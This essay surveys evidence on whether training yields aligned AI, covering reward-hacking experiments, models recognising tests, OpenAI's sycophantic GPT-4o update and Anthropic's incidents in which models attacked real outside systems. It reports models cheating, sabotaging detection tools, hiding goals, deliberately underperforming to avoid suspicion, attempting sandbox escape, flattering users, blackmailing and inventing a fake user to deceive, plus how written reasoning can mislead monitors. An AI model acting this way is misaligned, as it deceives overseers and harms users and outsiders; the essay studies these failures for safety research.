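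As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, its scores on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour became much worse, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. It cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, in half of its responses it reasoned about how to hide them and appear well behaved. When they had it work on the code for their own project, including a tool for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

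The team then tried to repair the model with RLHF on ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes a series of actions. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the repair had worked. Safety training on more varied prompts was more effective, which suggests that the chat training had taught the model to behave well in chats rather than in general.

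Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also reduced its misbehaviour elsewhere by 75–90%, though it still cheated on more than 99% of tasks. Wichers and colleagues tested this technique, called inoculation prompting, on smaller problems.

This is some of the best evidence for Turner's view. The model cheated in the same ways and earned the same rewards with and without permission, so the rewards alone can't explain why one version became malicious and the other mostly didn't. The difference seems to have come from how the model understood its own behaviour when it was rewarded. A model that cheats against instructions may come to see itself as a rule-breaker. A simple desire for reward also doesn't explain why the model helped malicious people, since it earned no reward for doing so.

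The researchers had told the model how to cheat and chosen tasks where cheating was possible, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. However, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games in which models often learned to exploit built-in loopholes without being told to. The loopholes included a score the model could tamper with and work it could mark itself.

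### Why some traits spread

The Anthropic experiment and the o3 measurements raise the question of which traits reinforcement learning makes more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework for answering it called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is any feature of a model's behaviour or reasoning that can become more or less common, such as cheating or thinking about the grader. The framework expresses changes in a trait's frequency in terms of measurable training pressures. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

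The simplest such pressure is a difference in reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay on the same problem, starts from something close to the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If a share $p$ of a model's attempts has the trait, then one step of training changes that share by

$$\Delta p = \eta\, p\,(1-p)\,(\bar R_{\text{with}} - \bar R_{\text{without}})$$

where the two $\bar R$ terms are the average rewards of attempts with and without the trait, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts, and those attempts earn 0.7 on average while the others earn 0.6. With $\eta$ at 1, the share rises to 10.9% after one step. If the model thinks about its grader in only one attempt in 1,000, the same advantage adds just 0.01 percentage points. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it is useful. The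 trait also doesn't have to cause the higher reward, since the equation compares only averages. This fits Turner's point that training selects for anything that regularly accompanies reward.

Models train in many environments, or kinds of task, and what they learn in one can carry over to others. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If they all take place in one environment, the model has all 10,000 to learn a trick that works only there. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, the model has only 100 attempts to learn each local trick. But it can practice a general strategy in every environment. If half of what it learns about that strategy in one environment carries over to each of the others, it has the equivalent of $100 + 0.5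 \times 9{,}900 = 5{,}050$ attempts at the strategy in each environment.

But doing what the instructions ask is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honest work. In the essay's mathematical model, greater variety leads to reward-seeking, assuming that thinking about the grader earns more reward on average and carries over between environments at least as well as skill at particular tasks. Reward-seeking can then take over even if it starts out extremely rare, provided the training is varied enough. It can also take over without an initial advantage if the AI gets better at it quickly.

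The essay describes its assumptions as unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and that skills learned from one kind of attempt don't help with the other. One commenter objected that the essay's model leaves out the effort of thinking about the grader. If an AI has to learn the task anyway, reasoning about who will mark it may be wasted effort. Reward-seeking should therefore have the largest advantage where graders make exploitable mistakes, and little or none where they are accurate.

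Varied training fixed the CoinRun agents because running right stopped earning points once the coins moved. It is less promising against reward-seeking, since in every environment a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores at least as well as one that pursues the intended task. Adding environments removes only the wrong goals that score badly in some of them.

These arguments favour reward-seeking more than scheming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that both give a model a single goal that applies in every situation. But a schemer must also track why it is pursuing reward and when to stop. This extra reasoning is never used in training, so it may disappear, leaving a model that aims only to score well.

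### Models that recognise tests

A model can adapt to its grader only if it detects that it is being graded. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

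Newer models seem to be better at recognising tests. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than earlier models of knowing it was in an evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the model took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, but the other findings make this improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured misbehaviour rate is 2%. If a new version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although its behaviour in real use is no better.

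Some models also consider how their work will look to an observer. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that accessed the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This suggests the model was not simply trying to get the highest score.

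A model may recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway, so recognising a test does not prove reward-seeking. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, became less aware of tests and still behaved better. But awareness may weaken the effect of corrective training. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which training against scheming carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The model may have learned to behave well only when it notices a grader.

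### A habit of thinking about the grader

The o3 results and the experiment on Fable 5's internal activity favour Kumar's rejoinder, because they show models using beliefs about their graders to decide what to do. The effect of permission to cheat favours Turner, because it shows that the same rewards can produce models with very different characters. These findings are compatible, since thinking about the grader is a habit of thought, and by Turner's account, reward will strengthen that habit if it often precedes a high score. Training would then work as Turner says, and could still lead to the outcome Kumar describes when models are graded on thousands of programming tasks.

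A habit is less dangerous than a settled goal because it may appear only in situations like those that produced it. O3's grader gap grew much more on some sets of tasks than on others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise describes models' tendency to take unintended actions to score well as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a consistent motive. The evidence so far is against Kumar's stronger claim that a good optimiser will produce a model devoted to approval, but it gives little reason to expect the tendency to stay incoherent as developers do more reinforcement learning.

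The third premise, in the form the optimists need, is therefore too strong. Even accurate judgements can't determine whether training produces a model that wants to help or one that wants to please the grader. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests that if training determines a model's actions more tightly than its motives, developers may be able to influence the motives by other means, even in environments that reward bad behaviour. One such means is to add a line to the prompt giving the model permission to cheat.

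To find out whether such methods work, developers need measurements that separate the two motives. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing models for reward-seeking throughout training. A sudden rise in the grader gap during training might also reveal that a grader has begun to reward something its developers didn't intend. The researchers are unsure how long their method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone had implanted its beliefs about the grader and hide how it would otherwise behave.

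## Whether developers notice and repair errors in time

If a model can learn to hide a fault from one measurement, its safety depends on what else its developers check and how soon. The optimists' fourth premise is that developers find and fix the errors left by training before those errors do great harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described errors that got past their tests. OpenAI withdrew its faulty model within days, while one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months.

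### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

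Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and that two changes each add 0.6 points to it. Either change alone leaves the honest answer 0.4 points ahead, but both together put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training moves the model towards flattery.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests they used to approve releases measured it. They weighed the testers' unease against the good results elsewhere and released the model, a decision OpenAI later called "the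 wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because thumbs-up ratings were one of its measures. If training had raised those ratings by teaching the model to flatter, the test would have recorded the flattery as an improvement.

Users soon complained in public. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, which it provided. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

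Optimists see this as the development loop working. People noticed a fault that no test had measured, and OpenAI removed it within five days of the first release. The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

Critics can point out that the numerical measures all supported the release and that the public had to find the fault. OpenAI could also repair it quickly only because it still had an older version to restore. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the fault on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is probably a better proxy, but people can be satisfied for years with an adviser who misleads them.

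Users supplied both the ratings that helped cause the problem and the complaints that exposed it. A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating one answer, and is usually the person it flatters. Users who complained could compare many answers, including ones given to other people, so they could probably see the pattern more easily. They might not have complained about milder flattery. Naveed and Fain found that people rated an ordinary assistant no lower than more flattering ones, so a model that flattered only a little too much could have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

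### Four incidents that the audits did not predict

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes errors that were much harder to notice. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity exercises from the same supplier. In these exercises, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of activity.

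Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and reported them in July 2026. In August, its staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, when they realised that the search had missed some runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This process found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

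Two searches can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If one search finds $n_1$ faults, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the total number is about

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

provided that the searches are independent and all the faults are equally easy to find. Searches that found 30 and 40 faults, with 24 in common, would suggest 50 in total. Together they would have found 46, leaving 4 undiscovered. Anthropic's two searches found three and four incidents, with three in common, which suggests that none remain. But the numbers are tiny, and the company already knew about all four when it ran the larger search. The estimate also takes no account of faults that neither search could recognise.

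The cause of the incidents was not immediately clear when they were found. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that the systems they were attacking were simulated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a criticism of the company for telling Congress much the same in a letter that it later walked back. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

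The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when it read an unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet.

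The repair depends on the diagnosis. Cutting off internet access would have been enough if the configuration error had been the whole problem, but it would not have changed how the model reasoned. That reasoning could also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the researchers tested it on the incident. When they removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that can stop a run in progress caught such behaviour reliably.

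The other incidents varied in severity. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it had reached a real company but assumed the company was within the exercise's scope. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when the researchers replayed the episode. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 involved in the January incident had accidentally made its task impossible and repeatedly tried to give up, but a fault in the test software stopped it from doing so.

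### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it identified a decision that it now considers a mistake. It had trained two versions of the model. The first practised on some deliberately impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second was trained without that practice and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. As with GPT-4o, the developer chose a version that people liked despite a weak warning.

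Later experiments suggest that the missing training mattered. Anthropic rated biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. A version of Mythos 5 with more alignment training averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic had chosen.

The company also built tests that recreate parts of the incidents in simulation. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the systems the model has permission to attack. In another, the model cannot finish an ordinary technical task without trying to escape its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works. The table gives the share of runs in which some of the models misbehaved.

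| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but they did no better than the older Opus 4.7 in the hacking exercise.

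Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the automated auditor that runs the tests actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use. In the hacking exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If they had good evidence for this, their behaviour may be less worrying than it looks. But a model that tends to reach that conclusion whenever it is convenient would act the same way in the test and could do real damage outside it.

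The newest models had the lowest scores for biased reasoning, which is better evidence for the optimists. Anthropic had not been tracking this fault closely before it investigated the incidents, so it could not have chosen its training methods to improve those scores. The new scenarios are now a standard part of its testing before release, so future models should do better on them. But by Wentworth's argument about the outermost signal, a good result will gradually become weaker evidence.

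### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

Anthropic reports regularly on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The second argument relies partly on the company's own alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

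METR's best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

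This gives the fourth premise little support, because a developer whose models are too weak to cause a catastrophe will avoid one whether or not it is good at finding errors. METR's reason for reassurance also weakens as models become more capable, unless safeguards and alignment training prevent the catastrophes that models are now too weak to cause.

The review was itself limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, although METR says that there were no redactions and that its conclusions did not change. Anthropic has since given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). METR is also investigating the four incidents, under an agreement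 that lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. Outside investigators may still miss what Anthropic's staff missed, but they have less reason to prefer an explanation that suits Anthropic.

### AI agents that run the repair loop

Automation could make repairs much faster. Chen and colleagues had AI agents propose, train and test fixes for ten known alignment failures, with five agents working on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the earlier results, described its proposed method before seeing how well it worked, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent shared the result with the others.

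The score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance a method had closed on each benchmark:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the geometric mean is zero. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise.

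For deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure also uses the best of roughly 150 noisy scores from each search, so luck inflates it somewhat.

In August 2026, Anthropic also described a test on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, that had not yet gone through most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods within 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. If this holds up in practice, developers could repair a fault within days of learning how to measure it.

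In the main experiment, a monitor found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8, the model that ran the agents, still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The Mythos 5 incident gives some reason for doubt, since a model can also write a false justification that the monitor accepts.

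Anthropic acknowledges that even its auditing tool is only a proxy for real-world misalignment. Some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. For example, Anthropic had no dedicated test for biased reasoning before the incidents, so agents that improve scores on existing tests would have had no biased-reasoning score to raise. The experiment also didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

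Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating alignment research could produce safety assessments that are convincing but catastrophically wrong, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, because much of this research consists of tasks without clear criteria for success. Chen and colleagues consider their own experiment comparatively safe because they use a benchmark to determine whether a repair has worked. But someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and there are no clear criteria for that judgement.

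### Models that look aligned either way

The possibility that repairs only hide faults also underlies an objection to Barak, who takes the improvement in measured alignment as good news. Barak accepts that monitoring and tests miss things and that models sometimes recognise tests, but argues that these checks have some value, so the gap between observed and actual alignment is limited. A critic replied that AI companies need a usable product, so they will keep working on any misalignment they can observe. Their models will therefore come to look aligned whether or not the underlying problem has gone away. On this view, the improvement would be expected either way.

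Barak has also said that when people use the models, the more capable ones seem better aligned. Another critic responded that everyday use can also fail to reveal misalignment.

The best reply to the objection is that the two views make different predictions. If developers were mostly hiding faults, the faults should keep appearing on tests that didn't influence the choice of repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this prediction, because it almost stopped blackmailing people in familiar scenarios but misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 in very different ones. The scores for biased reasoning count against the prediction, as do the agents' repairs that carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. The evidence is mixed, but it shows that some repairs work beyond the tests that prompted them.

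Anthropic's search of its transcripts was another check that nobody had trained the models to pass. It uncovered worse behaviour than the audits had predicted, but Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that a model had coordinated with others, concealed evidence or pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. These findings roughly match the limited gap that Barak expects.

Anthropic's assessment left out a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a talk in which Christiano said that a Claude agent in one of the institute's tests had hidden its actions from a person and invented a second user to make its request look reasonable. This shows that a model can try to deceive people who might otherwise notice an error. It is not evidence of a secret long-term goal, because the agent was still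 trying to complete its task.

Barak's argument is weakest against a model that has such a goal and behaves well whenever anyone might be watching. It would score as aligned on every measure, including those nobody had trained it on. Barak accepts that developers need to watch for this.

### Which errors announce themselves

Users can alert developers to an error if they recognise it, object to it and have a way to report it. GPT-4o's flattery met all these conditions. Wide use also exposes rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, an audit of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including it, but 10 million conversations will produce it about 100 times. If the fault is an insult or a program that crashes, some of those users will probably complain.

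Even common errors can produce few complaints if users can't see them or don't mind them. The students in Wen's experiment accepted wrong programs that passed their simple tests, and someone who gets bad advice in a pleasant tone may give it a thumbs-up. To find such errors, developers have to compare the model's work with something other than users' approval, such as a careful expert review or the eventual outcome.

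The four incidents at Anthropic left clear evidence in the transcripts, but nobody had looked for it. Developers can find errors like these by searching more thoroughly, as long as they keep full records and know roughly what to search for. Errors that leave no distinctive trace are harder to find. For example, if a model does slightly worse safety research than it could, each transcript may look like an honest attempt.

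The more damage a model could do before developers find an error, the less time they can safely take to find it. Christiano expects better graders to help for a few more generations of models, but he told Patel in November 2026 that AI companies' risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for them to notice when things began to go wrong and respond appropriately. He thinks there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year if there is no slowdown. An error that took as long to find as Anthropic's January incident would go unnoticed for more than half of that year.
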